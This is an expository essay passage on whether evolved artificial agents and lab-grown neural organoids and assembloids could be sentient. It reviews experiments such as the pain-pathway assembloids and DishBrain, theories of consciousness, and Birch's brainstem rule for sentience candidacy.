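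Even small studies can create large numbers of agents. Bernard and colleagues evolved 30 populations for 9,000 generations each, counting the preliminary ones, with 10 new robots per generation, for a total of 2.7 million robots in one version of the experiment. Kanagawa and Doya kept several hundred prey alive at a time for nearly 500 generations, so a single run probably included more than 100,000 short-lived prey. We have no good reason to think any of these agents felt anything. But using the same methods with much more complex agents could harm more individuals in one run than an animal laboratory could in decades.

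However, selection requires only that some agents leave more copies than others, not that any are harmed. Bernard and colleagues' robots never starved or got hurt, and the unsuccessful ones had no descendants. Deleting a sentient agent painlessly might still wrong it by depriving it of a future, but that is a different and more disputed harm than making it suffer. But the worlds most likely to produce the markers of pain are those in which agents can be injured, so researchers cannot remove the risk of injury and still study how responses to it evolve.

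Researchers would also not know when to stop a run. Sentience, if it evolved, might appear gradually, partway through and in only part of the population. Bejjani and colleagues' largest worlds take about 10 hours to complete two million steps on a single chip. If researchers left such a run going overnight and found agents tending wounds in the morning, other agents that might have been sentient would already have died.

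## What neural organoids are and what they have been shown to do

Neural organoids consist of living cells, so the main objection to sentience in emulations and evolved agents, that software is not alive, does not apply to them. Doubts about their sentience arise from how little of a nervous system they contain, and researchers have been adding some of the missing parts.

### From stem cells to assembloids

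Most organoids begin as cells from a donor's skin, hair or blood. Researchers reprogram these into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell in the body. They can also use stem cells from donated IVF embryos or, more rarely, brain tissue from terminated pregnancies (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Neural organoids*, 2026).

The stem cells first clump into a ball. Researchers use nutrients and chemical signals to turn the ball into early nervous tissue, let its cells multiply, and then wait months for them to mature into neurons and supporting glial cells. Giandomenico, Mierau and colleagues (2018), in *Cerebral organoids at the air-liquid interface generate diverse nerve tracts*, started each organoid with 18,000 stem cells and tiny fibres from surgical sutures. From day 35 they added a protein gel to help the tissue form the beginnings of a cortex.

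Researchers don't put an organoid's individual cells in place. Sergiu Pașca, the Stanford neuroscientist who pioneered assembloids, says in Goldman's *By re-creating neural pathway in dish* (2025) that researchers can build working circuits without understanding exactly how the cells wire themselves up, provided they start with the right parts and join them correctly. This makes an organoid far easier to produce than an emulation, but it also means that a laboratory can grow a working circuit that nobody fully understands.

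The chemical signals determine which brain region the tissue models. A guided organoid models one region, such as the cortex, hippocampus, thalamus, midbrain or spinal cord, while an unguided organoid develops a mixture of regions. In 2013 Madeline Lancaster and colleagues, who introduced the term "organoid" for neural tissue, saw areas resembling cortex, midbrain, hindbrain and retina form in their cultures. Laboratories still struggle to reproduce one another's organoids, but guided ones can be fairly uniform. The review *Bioengineered human brain organoids and organ-on-chip platforms* cites a study of 21 organoids modelling part of the forebrain, 95% of which produced a very similar set of cortical cell types.

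Researchers make an assembloid by placing two or more organoids side by side and leaving them to fuse. Neurons from one organoid grow or migrate into another and form connections there. Several groups made the first assembloids in 2017.

### What organoids lack, and why size settles little

Most organoids have no blood vessels. Oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surrounding liquid, so an organoid that grows beyond a few millimetres starts to die in the middle. Most also lack sense organs, a body and a working brainstem. They usually resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception.

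Organoids lack a brainstem partly because of what researchers have chosen to grow. Unguided organoids can contain tissue resembling parts of one, and laboratories make midbrain organoids to study Parkinson's disease. But Birch's brainstem rule requires a working brainstem or an equivalent, and a cluster of the right cell types may not qualify as either.

Zimmer (2025), in The New York Times, describes peppercorn-sized organoids with up to two million cells. He notes that one can contain more neurons than a honeybee's brain, which has roughly a million. Even if all two million cells were neurons, a mouse brain would have about 35 times as many and a human brain about 43,000 times as many.

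People draw opposite conclusions from such figures. The comparison with a bee sounds alarming because many scientists consider bees possibly sentient, and Zimmer reports that some bioethicists have asked whether computers built from organoids with more neurons might be too. But the case for bees depends on what they do and on structures such as the central complex, and a ball of cortical tissue has no equivalent. Nor is it very reassuring that organoids have far fewer neurons than a human brain, since Birch classes adult flies as sentience candidates and a fruit fly's brain has only about 140,000 neurons. Many organoids would already have enough neurons to be candidates if numbers were what mattered.

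### Why researchers grow them

Organoids let scientists watch human brain tissue develop, which they cannot do in the womb. Scientists have used them to study how the Zika virus damages the fetal brain, and have compared organoids from humans and other apes to find out why human brains grow larger. They can also combine cells from several donors in one organoid, called a chimeroid, to see whether a toxic substance affects some people's cells more than others'.

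The work on Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects the heart and brain, has come closest to a treatment. Pașca's group made assembloids from patients' cells and saw that certain neurons migrated abnormally. They found a drug that restored normal migration in the dish. In November 2025 Pașca told Zimmer that the first patient would probably receive it in early 2026, after safety tests in animals.

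Drugs for brain disorders often work in animals and then fail in people, partly because the brains differ. Tests on human tissue might reveal such failures earlier, and the UK government hopes organoids will help replace laboratory animals. So far organoids have replaced animals only in part. The Timothy syndrome drug still went through animal tests, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports concerns that transplanting organoids into animals could increase demand for laboratory animals.

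Replacing a mouse with a simple piece of cortical tissue in an experiment looks like a clear gain for welfare, because the mouse is a sentience candidate and the tissue is not. The gain becomes less certain as organoids become more like brains. Researchers have good reasons to develop them in that direction, because more realistic organoids are better models of disease.

### Organoids with the beginnings of eyes

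In an embryo, the eyes start as two pouches on the developing brain called optic vesicles. Gabriel and colleagues (2021), in *Human brain organoids assemble functionally integrated bilateral optic vesicles*, adapted an existing method so that organoids would form these pouches. The vesicles began to appear around day 30 and were visible within 60 days, roughly as in an embryo. According to the team's university, Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, 72% of 314 organoids, grown in 16 batches from four donors' cells, developed them.

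The vesicles contained early retinal cells and tissue resembling a lens and cornea, and nerve fibres connected the retina to other parts of the organoid. Light shone on the organoids triggered electrical activity. The tissue could regain its sensitivity after light had bleached it, as a retina does.

This response to light is not yet evidence of sight. Retinal cells respond to light whether or not cells further along use the signal, and the experiment did not test whether the rest of the organoid could tell one scene from another. It did show that an organoid can develop the beginnings of a sense organ without anyone attaching one, so it is no longer true that all organoids lack senses.

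### Organoids that moved a muscle

In a 2019 study, Giandomenico and colleagues cut organoids into slices and kept them on a porous membrane, with nutrients below and air above. With better access to oxygen, the slices stayed healthy for up to five months and grew thick bundles of nerve fibres, some of which extended out of the tissue.

The researchers then placed a section of a mouse embryo's spinal column nearby, with its nerves and back muscles intact. Within two to three weeks, human fibres had grown into the mouse spinal cord and formed synapses with its motor neurons. The muscles began to contract in a coordinated way at irregular intervals.

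Mouse muscle attached to spinal cord can twitch without any organoid, so the team needed controls. Muscles with no human connection twitched more weakly and with less coordination, and the strong contractions stopped when the researchers cut the human fibres. Stimulating the fibres directly with a brief electrical pulse also made the muscle contract. A larger current made it contract more, and it could follow pulses of up to one per second. The contraction began about 280 milliseconds after the pulse, which suggests that the signal passed through several neurons and that the current did not act on the muscle itself. Tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve impulses, prevented the response until the researchers washed it out.

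Together these controls are convincing evidence that the organoid drove the muscle. But the contractions were not actions in the ordinary sense, because the tissue had no information about the muscle's surroundings and nothing to gain from moving it. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Cerebral organoids at the air-liquid interface generate nerve tracts with functional output* (2019) adds that such organoids lack the brain regions required for "higher cognition". This is true, but sentience does not require higher cognition, so it does little to settle whether the organoids could feel.

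### A pain pathway without the unpleasantness

In an experiment that sounds much more worrying, Pașca's group joined four organoids in the order in which a signal from the skin travels (Kim, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2025, *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*). The first modelled the sensory neurons that detect damage, and the others modelled the spinal cord, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and the cortex. Each had close to a million cells. After about 100 days side by side, they had fused into a strand about a centimetre long.

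The team used a rabies virus, which passes from neuron to neuron across synapses, to trace the connections along the strand. Waves of activity had begun to travel from the sensory end to the cortical end without any stimulation. Applying capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, to the sensory organoid set off such waves immediately.

The team then altered a sodium channel called Nav1.7, which is common in the neurons that detect painful stimuli. People with an overactive version can suffer extreme pain, and people without a working version feel none. In assembloids with the overactive version, waves were more frequent and the four parts fired more in sync. When the team disabled the channel, the sensory neurons still responded to a painful chemical, but the rest of the strand no longer fired in sync with them. The assembloids' activity therefore changed in the same direction as a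 person's pain would, which makes assembloids promising for testing painkillers.

The strand lacks the part of the system that makes pain unpleasant. In a person, signals from an injury take at least two routes through the brain. One leads to the somatosensory cortex and helps the person locate the injury and judge how intense the sensation is. The other leads to regions such as the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, and is closely tied to how bad the pain feels. The assembloid models only the first route. A patient who had taken Birch's imaginary drug against unpleasantness could still sense where the pain was and how intense it was, but would not mind it.

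Pașca says that the assembloids do not feel pain, because other brain centres would have to process the signals first. Sitaraman, in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish*, instead describes the missing half as the descending pathway, through which the brain acts on the spinal cord. The assembloids lack that too, but neuroscientists mostly credit this pathway with making pain stronger or weaker, and less with making it unpleasant.

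Kirsty Bannister, a pain neuroscientist at Imperial College London, told Sitaraman she would like to see a model with both the ascending and descending pathways, which would be a better model of chronic pain. But the descending pathway runs through the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region that Panksepp thought essential to basic feelings. On a midbrain theory of sentience, an assembloid with a working periaqueductal grey would be harder to dismiss as a candidate for sentience than the present one.

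### Organoids that live for years

Until recently, organoids' short lives limited how far they could develop. In August 2026 Irene Faravelli, Noelia Antón-Bolaños and colleagues, in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard, described cortical organoids that survived for over five years. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) gives the longest survival as nearly six years, which Harvard says was three times the previous record. The team kept some organoids for two more years before ending the experiment, according to Scientific American.

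The researchers tested whether the cells kept developing or only stayed alive. As human cells age, chemical tags build up on their DNA in a predictable pattern, so the team could estimate the organoids' age with formulas developed from tissue taken from people. The estimates matched the time the organoids had spent in the dish. The cells also began to use their genes in ways typical of the brain after birth.

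In another test, the team mixed immature cells from nine-month-old organoids with cells from organoids only 15 days old. Within two weeks, the older cells were producing types of neuron that normally appear at about two months. They had skipped the early steps, which suggests that the cells themselves retain information about how far they have developed.

Zimmer writes that the neurons in a five-year-old organoid resemble those of a kindergartner. The comparison applies only to the cells, since the organoid as a whole has no body and has had no childhood. The neurons were also not all healthy. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that the long-lived organoids started to lose neuronal signals at about one year and kept losing them as they aged.

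The team addressed this by moving a separate set of organoids at 70 days to a liquid with less glucose and a more natural balance of salts. After a year these had more neurons, more mature synapses and stronger network activity than organoids in the usual liquid, and they were still firing in bursts after two years. The oldest organoids were therefore not the ones in which this activity was recorded. Alysson Muotri, whose group has compared organoids' electrical rhythms with those of preterm infants, told The Transmitter that gene activity does not always reveal which proteins a cell makes, and that few laboratories will want to wait five years.

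Arlotta agrees that the field should look for faster methods. Her group has begun giving organoids retina-like cells and exposing the organoids to light, because she suspects that stimulation will make them more complex and help them last longer.

### DishBrain

DishBrain, the most famous experiment with human neurons in a dish, used a flat layer of cortical neurons grown on a grid of electrodes (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*). The cells connected with one another, but they did not form the three-dimensional structure that defines an organoid.

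The researchers chose one area of the grid for input and others for output. The location of the stimulation represented the ball's position in a game of Pong, and the rate of stimulation represented how close the ball was. A computer moved the paddle according to the activity in the output areas. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed.

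This feedback rule comes from the free energy principle of Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. According to the principle, nervous systems tend to act in ways that make their input more predictable. If this is true even of cells in a dish, their activity should change until the paddle misses less often.

Both human and mouse cultures improved modestly with feedback, though they still missed often. Kagan and colleagues found no learning in cultures that received information about the ball but no feedback. The improvement might occur because random stimulation after a miss disrupts the pattern of activity that caused the miss, while a regular signal after a hit leaves the pattern alone, so successful patterns tend to persist. If so, the cultures could improve without the cells wanting to hit the ball or minding when they miss it.

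The NESS (2022), a sceptical blog, objected even to the claim that the cells played Pong, arguing that the game was just one of hundreds of ways the researchers could have displayed the signals. The blog considered "sentience" in the paper's title far more misleading. The paper used the word in the very broad sense that Birch criticised, but news readers did not see the definition first. Medical Xpress' *'Sentient' brain cells in dish learn to play video game* (2022) opened by claiming that the cells showed "intelligent and sentient behavior".

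The authors also had a commercial interest in the result. Byrne's *Human Brain Cells in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* includes their declaration that Kagan worked for Cortical Labs and that Kagan and Kitchen both held shares in it. The comparison with cultures that received no feedback is a sensible control, and the commercial interest is no reason to reject the data, but it is a reason to be wary of the vocabulary. The word "sentience" has already spread to the ethics literature, where the full title of *Playing Brains*, a paper on DishBrain, refers to "silicon sentience", although the cells in DishBrain were biological.

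### Computing with organoids

Other groups have connected actual organoids to computers. In 2023 Feng Guo's team at Indiana University converted recordings of eight people saying two vowels into electrical signals and sent them to an organoid. They then trained a computer to identify the vowel from the organoid's response. Zimmer reports that the system, called Brainoware, did fairly well after two days of training. In another team's later experiment, a robot scanned Braille letters and an organoid received a different pattern of stimulation for each letter. Software identified the letter from the response with 61% accuracy for a single organoid and 83% when the researchers combined data from several.

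In both cases a conventional program learned to read the organoid's activity. As with the fly connectomes that seemed to play computer games, good performance does not show how much the biological part contributed. To find out, researchers would need to train the same program directly on the original signals and compare the results. An organoid could also transform signals usefully without learning anything, just as a prism separates colours.

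Companies already sell access to such systems. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that Cortical Labs charges about $35,000 for the CL1, a device containing cultured neurons and an interface for running experiments on them, and also offers access online. The Swiss company FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month for remote use of its neural cultures and gives some research groups free access. Customers can upload code that stimulates the cells and receive the responses in real time.

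These machines are unlikely to compete with ordinary computers. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Zimmer that the idea is "fundamentally misguided", because neurons evolved for particular biological tasks and will not make an all-purpose computer. Pașca called it "ludicrous" to attribute intelligence to cells in a dish. Guo is more optimistic. He has built phone-sized devices that each link half a dozen organoids, and he hopes to scale them up to hundreds of clusters of neurons.

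The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, who works with Guo, thinks today's assembloids are too simple to suffer but worries about large arrays of this kind. He suggests that an array able to remember earlier signals might come to dread their return. A university laboratory that built one would know what it was doing to the tissue, but FinalSpark may not, because it does not require its customers to disclose how they intend to use the organoids.

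## What would count as evidence of sentience in an organoid

Even if an array of organoids came to dread a signal, as Hyun fears, it could not flinch or cry out. An organoid without electrodes is more isolated still, because no signal from outside reaches it. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini call a conscious system an "island of awareness" if sensory input does not shape its experiences and it cannot express them through movement. Besides organoids, they consider whole brains kept working outside the body and hemispheres surgically disconnected from the rest of the brain.

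People can remain conscious with almost no contact with the world. Some surgical patients under ketamine are unresponsive yet have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the most severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, patients lose all movement and much of their sensation, and can look brain-dead. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious. However, all these patients had spent years seeing, hearing and moving beforehand, so their experiences do not show that tissue could become conscious without ever having had a body.

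Most existing tests for sentience don't work on an isolated organoid. Many criteria for pain in animals require behaviour. Doctors sometimes detect consciousness in unresponsive patients by asking them to imagine something, or by recording how the brain reacts to an unexpected sound. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) points out that an organoid can neither understand the request nor hear the sound. Connecting the tissue to senses and muscles would make some behavioural tests possible. But *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) warns that if the connected tissue showed no pain behaviour, the reason might be poor muscle control rather than a lack of sentience. For an isolated organoid, the evidence has to come from its structure and activity.

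### Brain waves like a preterm infant's

The best-known evidence from electrical activity comes from a 2019 study by Trujillo, Muotri and colleagues, who grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded from them every week. The organoids were quiet for long periods, with short bursts in which many neurons fired together. Over the months, the bursts became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them became more variable. The brain waves of preterm infants change in broadly the same way.

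The team then trained a statistical model to estimate an infant's age from its brain waves, using recordings from preterm infants of 24 to 38 weeks. The training data included no organoids. When the team applied the model to organoids older than 25 weeks, its estimates were better than chance and correlated moderately with the organoids' real ages.

This shows that some features of the activity change with age in the same direction in both, but not that the activity is the same. The model relied on whatever similarities existed and did not measure the size of the differences. A formula that estimates children's ages from their heights would also tend to rank young trees correctly by age, since both grow. Birch notes the same limits but still calls the result "a wake-up call", because it shows that organoids keep developing if researchers let them.

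Even a much closer match would leave open whether the tissue felt anything, because cortex can produce organised rhythms without being conscious. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments on slabs of cortex cut off from the rest of an animal's brain. Slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres produced a burst of activity only about every 10 to 30 seconds, while slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres produced about one slow wave per second, much like an intact brain in dreamless sleep. An organoid that is silent for long periods and then bursts looks more like these slabs than like a waking brain.

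UCLA Health's *Stem cell-derived brain models offer a new window into how anesthesia works* (2026) reports that human assembloids can reproduce the hallmark electrical changes of general anaesthesia. In patients, these changes accompany the loss of consciousness. But anaesthetics act on the receptors of individual neurons and would alter a circuit's rhythms whether or not the circuit had been conscious, so the changes don't show that the assembloids had been conscious.

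### Comparing an organoid with a fetus

Another approach is to compare an organoid with stages of human brain development. Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu argue that we can be reasonably confident that an organoid lacks even rudimentary consciousness until it resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks. They propose no additional regulation for organoids below this level, which they think errs on the side of caution.

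Birch objects that nobody knows when sentience begins in a fetus. Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann, for example, have suggested treating fetuses as possibly sentient from 12 weeks, when the first fibres from the thalamus reach the tissue just below the developing cortex. A rule for organoids that depended on the answer for fetuses would replace one serious uncertainty with another. Birch would prefer mostly to use research on organoids to help show which features matter in a fetus. That will work only if scientists first find reliable markers of sentience in organoids.

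A second problem with the comparison is that an organoid has no single developmental age. The cells in Arlotta's oldest organoids had matured well past birth, so by cell maturity those organoids were past 20 weeks. But they model only the cortex, and have no thalamus to send fibres to it. The assembloid of the sensory pathway does have connections between thalamic and cortical tissue, but its cells are much younger. Whether either preparation has passed a fetal threshold therefore depends on which feature is compared.

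### What theories of consciousness imply

Scientists might be able to use a theory that explained consciousness in people to work out what to look for in tissue that cannot report anything. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried this with three theories of consciousness in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, without endorsing any of them.

The least familiar is the temporal circuit hypothesis, which links consciousness to constant movement between two states that depend on different brain networks. One network supports thoughts about oneself, and the other supports attention to the surroundings. For example, a driver on a routine journey daydreams until another car cuts in, and then attends only to the road. In people who are under anaesthesia or unconscious after a brain injury, activity reaches both networks less often.

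| Theory | What an organoid would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal circuit hypothesis | One system that represents itself, another that represents its surroundings, and regular switching between them | It has no senses, and nobody can assume that it has a self |
| Global neuronal workspace | A hub that receives information from specialised systems and broadcasts it to all of them | Scientists recognise such systems by what they do for a person, such as producing speech, and an isolated organoid does none of these things |
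| Integrated information theory | Neurons connected in both directions, so that together they affect one another more than separate groups would | Nobody can yet measure this in an organoid, and a kidney organoid might qualify too |

Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, are more confident. They argue that the workspace and integrated information theories allow for conscious organoids, and arguably even predict them as the tissue matures. As evidence for the workspace theory, they cite synchronised activity that spreads through an organoid's networks. This isn't enough, because a broadcast in the workspace theory carries particular information to systems that can use it. A generalised epileptic seizure also spreads synchronised activity across the whole cortex, but the person loses consciousness.

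Integrated information theory is more favourable to organoid consciousness, because it allows some consciousness in systems as simple as a single light sensor. But its supporters have not yet explained what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. Owen and colleagues infer that, on this theory, an organoid would be in pain only if its causal structure resembled the one that corresponds to pain in a human brain. Birch does not consider the full version of the theory a realistic possibility because, he argues, evidence does not support its claims about causally integrated systems in general.

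Experiments have not shown which theory is right. Allen Institute's *Landmark experiment sheds new light on the origins of consciousness* describes a direct test of two of the theories in people. The test found too little sustained connection at the back of the brain to support integrated information theory, and too little of the predicted activity at the front to support workspace theory. Neuroscience News reports a more general criticism from 2026, that many standard experiments reduce a person's awareness of an image in ways that also disrupt how well the brain processes it. For instance, they flash another image straight after it. A difference in brain activity might then reflect either change. If so, theories based on these experiments may describe information processing, which an organoid could carry out without feeling anything.

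People draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty because they set different thresholds for precaution. Croxford and Bayne require a "reasonable suspicion" of sentience, based on assumptions that experts broadly share. They cite a review that counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness, and argue that no single theory can justify such a suspicion. For Birch, one credible theory can be enough to make a system a candidate for sentience. His threshold suits decisions about precautions better, because requiring broad agreement would also exclude many animals that people already protect. But his approach depends heavily on judging which theories are credible.

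### Stimulating the tissue and measuring the response

Perturbational complexity, a measure developed by Massimini and colleagues, tests what a network is capable of doing rather than what it happens to be doing spontaneously. In a person, researchers stimulate one area of cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and use electrodes on the scalp to record how the response spreads. A program then compresses the recording, and the harder it is to compress, the higher the score.

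Suppose, as a simplified example, that researchers record from four sites at three moments after the pulse, and write 1 where the pulse caused a response and 0 where it did not:

| Response to the pulse | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything responds together | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| Only the stimulated site responds | 111 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| Sites respond in different ways | 110 | 100 | 010 | 111 |

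The first record compresses to "all ones" and the second to "ones at site 1 only". The third can hardly be compressed. A high score therefore requires a response that is both integrated, meaning that the pulse affects many sites, and varied, meaning that those sites do not all respond in the same way. Unrelated noise at each site should not raise the score, because the analysis keeps only activity that the pulse caused.

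In people, scores agree well with independent judgements of who is conscious, across a wide range of conditions. The method doesn't require the subject to sense, speak or move, so researchers could in principle use it on organoids, with electrodes instead of the magnet.

But they would not know how to interpret the score. In people, researchers learned which scores indicate consciousness by testing volunteers who could say whether they were conscious. In their letter *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen question whether measures validated this way can reveal awareness in isolated tissue. A high score might show only that the tissue is complex. Croxford and Bayne add that researchers must avoid false positives as well as false negatives, and that nobody has a well-grounded threshold for organoids.

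The measure also records from the cortex, so it provides little evidence about whether a preparation might be sentient because of its midbrain tissue, which matters most on some theories. A high score also doesn't show whether an experience is good or bad. The measure would be more useful for comparisons. If scores rose sharply after researchers connected a cortical organoid to a thalamic one, that would be a good reason to study the combination more closely, even without an agreed threshold.

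The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni wants scientists to settle such questions before they need the answers. In *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, Weiler (2026) reports that Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the workspace theory, set out an experimental framework in *Neuron* on 11 November 2026 for investigating whether organoids could acquire intelligence or even consciousness. Melloni does not think that present organoids are conscious, but she finds it conceivable that future ones could be, because the technology is advancing so fast. She and her colleagues also call for an international body to regulate the research.

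A laboratory that has spent years on an organoid will be tempted to explain away an unwelcome result. This is harder to do if it has agreed on the tests in advance and said what their results would mean. The tests would still need to be calibrated, because a test that works in people may give misleading results in tissue that differs so much from a human brain.

### The argument for the brainstem rule

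Birch's brainstem rule avoids some of these difficulties because it does not require anyone to choose between theories or interpret a complexity score. His argument starts from brain death:

1. A person whose brainstem has irreversibly stopped working is not sentient, however much cortical tissue remains. Doctors rely on this when they remove organs from brain-dead donors.
2. Theorists accept this for different reasons. On midbrain theories, the basis of sentience has gone. On cortex-centred theories, the cortex has lost what switches it on, like a computer without its power cable.
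3. Present organoids have no working brainstem either, so consistency supports the view that they are not sentience candidates.
4. On midbrain theories, a working midbrain is enough for at least a minimal form of sentience, even without a cortex. These theories are realistic possibilities.
5. Nobody is entitled to be confident that a working brainstem would stop being enough if the rest of the body were missing.
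6. Regulated arousal and sleep-wake cycles would indicate that the relevant mechanisms are working, and not merely that the right types of cell are present.

Birch concludes that an organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it has a brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The organoid could develop the brainstem itself or connect to one from an animal. Giandomenico and colleagues have already connected organoids to a mouse's spinal cord. Birch imagines a later experiment that uses the mouse's whole living brainstem.

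The broad agreement about brain death supports only the first three premises. People agree that a person cannot be sentient without a brainstem, but the rule depends on the possibility that a brainstem is enough for sentience. Someone who thinks sentience depends on the cortex can therefore accept the rule only by granting that midbrain theories might be right.

There is some evidence for that possibility. Children with hydranencephaly are born with a brainstem but without most of the cerebral cortex, and Birch classes them as sentience candidates. *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026) reports an argument by two neuroscientists that raw consciousness is located in the brainstem. Like Panksepp, they cite the effects of brain stimulation, but in people. Stimulating the cortex can make someone see light or hear sounds, but it almost never causes pain.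 LeDoux could reply that pain might involve a pattern of cortical activity too complex for an electrode to reproduce. But if the two neuroscientists are right, suffering may be particularly unlikely in cortical tissue, even if the tissue can support other experiences.

The fifth premise is more controversial because it allows something that is not a living animal to be a candidate for sentience. Birch agrees that scepticism about sentient tissue is a reasonable starting point, but argues that it should not become an assumption, because an organoid with a working brainstem would be intrinsically similar to an animal's brain that had lost its body.

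That comparison has become less hypothetical. Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and restored some cellular functions for several hours. They saw no brain-wide activity, but Bayne and colleagues note that the solution used in the experiment contained a substance that suppresses neural activity. If someone repeated the experiment without that substance and saw organised activity, few people would dismiss the possibility of sentience because the brain had no body.

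Candidacy also requires enough evidence to identify risks to the system and design precautions, and the argument covers this less fully. Sleep-wake cycles would not show what an organoid found unpleasant. Researchers would have some clues from what the same midbrain circuits do in animals, and they could test whether anaesthetics quieted the organoid's circuits. This is probably enough to begin assessing precautions, though it is much less evidence than they would have for a mouse.

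### Whether the rule misses sentient cortex

The rule gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition for candidacy. Birch says there may be other routes to candidacy, based on other theories. The argument therefore does not justify a committee in approving an experiment just because it checked the organoid for a brainstem and found none.

A cortical organoid could become sentient without a brainstem if sentience depends on the cortex and something other than a brainstem could activate the cortex. People often say that the systems below the cortex "enable" consciousness, which Bayne and colleagues explain can mean two things. If the midbrain is only a cause of consciousness, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace it, just as a cigarette can start a forest fire in place of lightning. If the midbrain's activity is part of what consciousness consists of, stimulating the cortex would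 not be enough.

They also suggest that isolated cortex might gradually adjust its own excitability and leave its sleep-like state without help. The comparison with brain death would then be less reassuring, because a brain-dead person's cortex developed alongside a brainstem and depended on it, while an organoid's cortex has never had one and might organise itself differently. This is speculative, but it is a good reason to prioritise investigating large cortical organoids with lasting, wake-like activity, even if they have no brainstem.

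### Whether an artificial regulator would count

Birch extends the rule to artificial equivalents of a brainstem, which engineers might build on a small scale long before they can repair a person's. It is not obvious what counts as an equivalent. A chip that stimulated an organoid strongly for sixteen hours a day and weakly for eight would regulate the tissue's arousal and produce something like a sleep-wake cycle. Although this might seem to satisfy the rule, the chip would not be equivalent to a brainstem on Birch's fuller list of what the midbrain does, because it would not register the body's needs, rank them or coordinate responses.

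On a cortex-centred theory in which the midbrain only keeps the cortex active, the chip could still matter if it moved the cortical tissue from slow waves into wake-like activity. It wouldn't need to produce a regular daily cycle. On a midbrain theory, the chip would have to evaluate needs and set priorities. Even then, it would satisfy only theorists who accept that an artificial system can do the midbrain's work. This reopens the dispute over whether sentience requires living tissue or only the right computation, which doesn't otherwise arise for organoids.

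Researchers who attach a regulator to an organoid should therefore ask whether it makes the tissue behave like waking cortex and whether the regulator itself does what a midbrain does. If either is true, they have a reason to assess the system before continuing. The first question is more urgent, because stimulating cortical tissue is much easier than imitating a midbrain.

### The case against conscious organoids

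Bayne helped popularise the idea of islands of awareness, but four years later he and Croxford argued that isolated organoids are not plausible candidates for consciousness. They argued this because they think a wide range of theories imply that consciousness depends both on having a body in an environment and on having representations, meaning internal states that stand for something.

Some philosophers hold that the basis of experience can extend from the brain into the body and surroundings. Croxford and Bayne do not rest their first constraint on this view, because it does not imply that the basis of experience must extend that far. They need the stronger claim that consciousness requires embodiment in some form. The paralysed patients do not refute that claim, since they had bodies and had used them for years.

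The second constraint seems harder for supporters of organoid consciousness to answer. A neuron in a person's visual cortex represents an edge partly because edges make it fire and the rest of the brain uses its signal to guide what the person does. Activity in an isolated organoid has no such connections. Supporters might reply that some feelings, such as vague distress, may represent very little, or that the tissue might represent its own state, such as a shortage of oxygen. But representing a shortage requires a system that detects it and responds to it. A midbrain does something close to this, and a cortical organoid lacks such a system.

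Both constraints apply only to isolated organoids, and Croxford and Bayne say that preparations with senses or movement raise different issues. Their argument therefore covers fewer and fewer of the most advanced experiments. For the organoids that laboratories grow today, it is broadly consistent with the brainstem rule. The two would conflict only if someone grew an organoid with a working brainstem but no senses or muscles.

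Matthew Owen, the philosopher who led the study of the three theories, describes a broader objection in *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious* (Undark, 2025). If consciousness is a certain kind of neural activity, an organoid that reproduced that activity would be conscious. But on another view, consciousness is a capacity of a subject, such as a person, who exercises it using the brain. If an organoid is only a part and not a subject, it could never be conscious, however closely its activity resembled a brain's. Some philosophers call it a "mereological fallacy" to say that a brain thinks or feels, because this attributes to a part what is true only of the whole.

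This objection correctly identifies a gap in arguments that infer experience directly from brain-like activity, but it doesn't explain what makes something a subject. If only a complete living organism can be a subject, then a pig's brain that had lost its body could not feel anything even if its activity were normal, which is hard to believe. If a working brain is enough, we still need to know how much of a brain is required, and an organoid with a brainstem and a cortex might have enough. Owen leaves the matter open. He thinks people should worry more about organoids than about AI, because organoids have more in common with human brains, but much less than about fetuses, which develop by a process known to produce conscious subjects.

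Wood and colleagues reply to the sceptics by comparing brain organoids with heart organoids, which begin to beat once they are mature enough. Brain organoids already develop many of the brain's features, so Wood and colleagues ask why consciousness alone should fail to appear. The comparison is weak because a single heart muscle cell can beat, while almost nobody thinks a single neuron is conscious. Consciousness probably depends on how brain regions are arranged and connected, and more growth does not guarantee the right arrangement. Croxford and Bayne note that organoids containing several regions often have them in random places, with some duplicated and others missing.

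Wood and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise confident predictions that organoids will not become conscious for decades. Many of those predictions cite small size or missing blood vessels, and laboratories are working to overcome both limits. They also restrict their own claim to organoids and assembloids with several regions, where further tests would be most useful.

### Findings that would move each side

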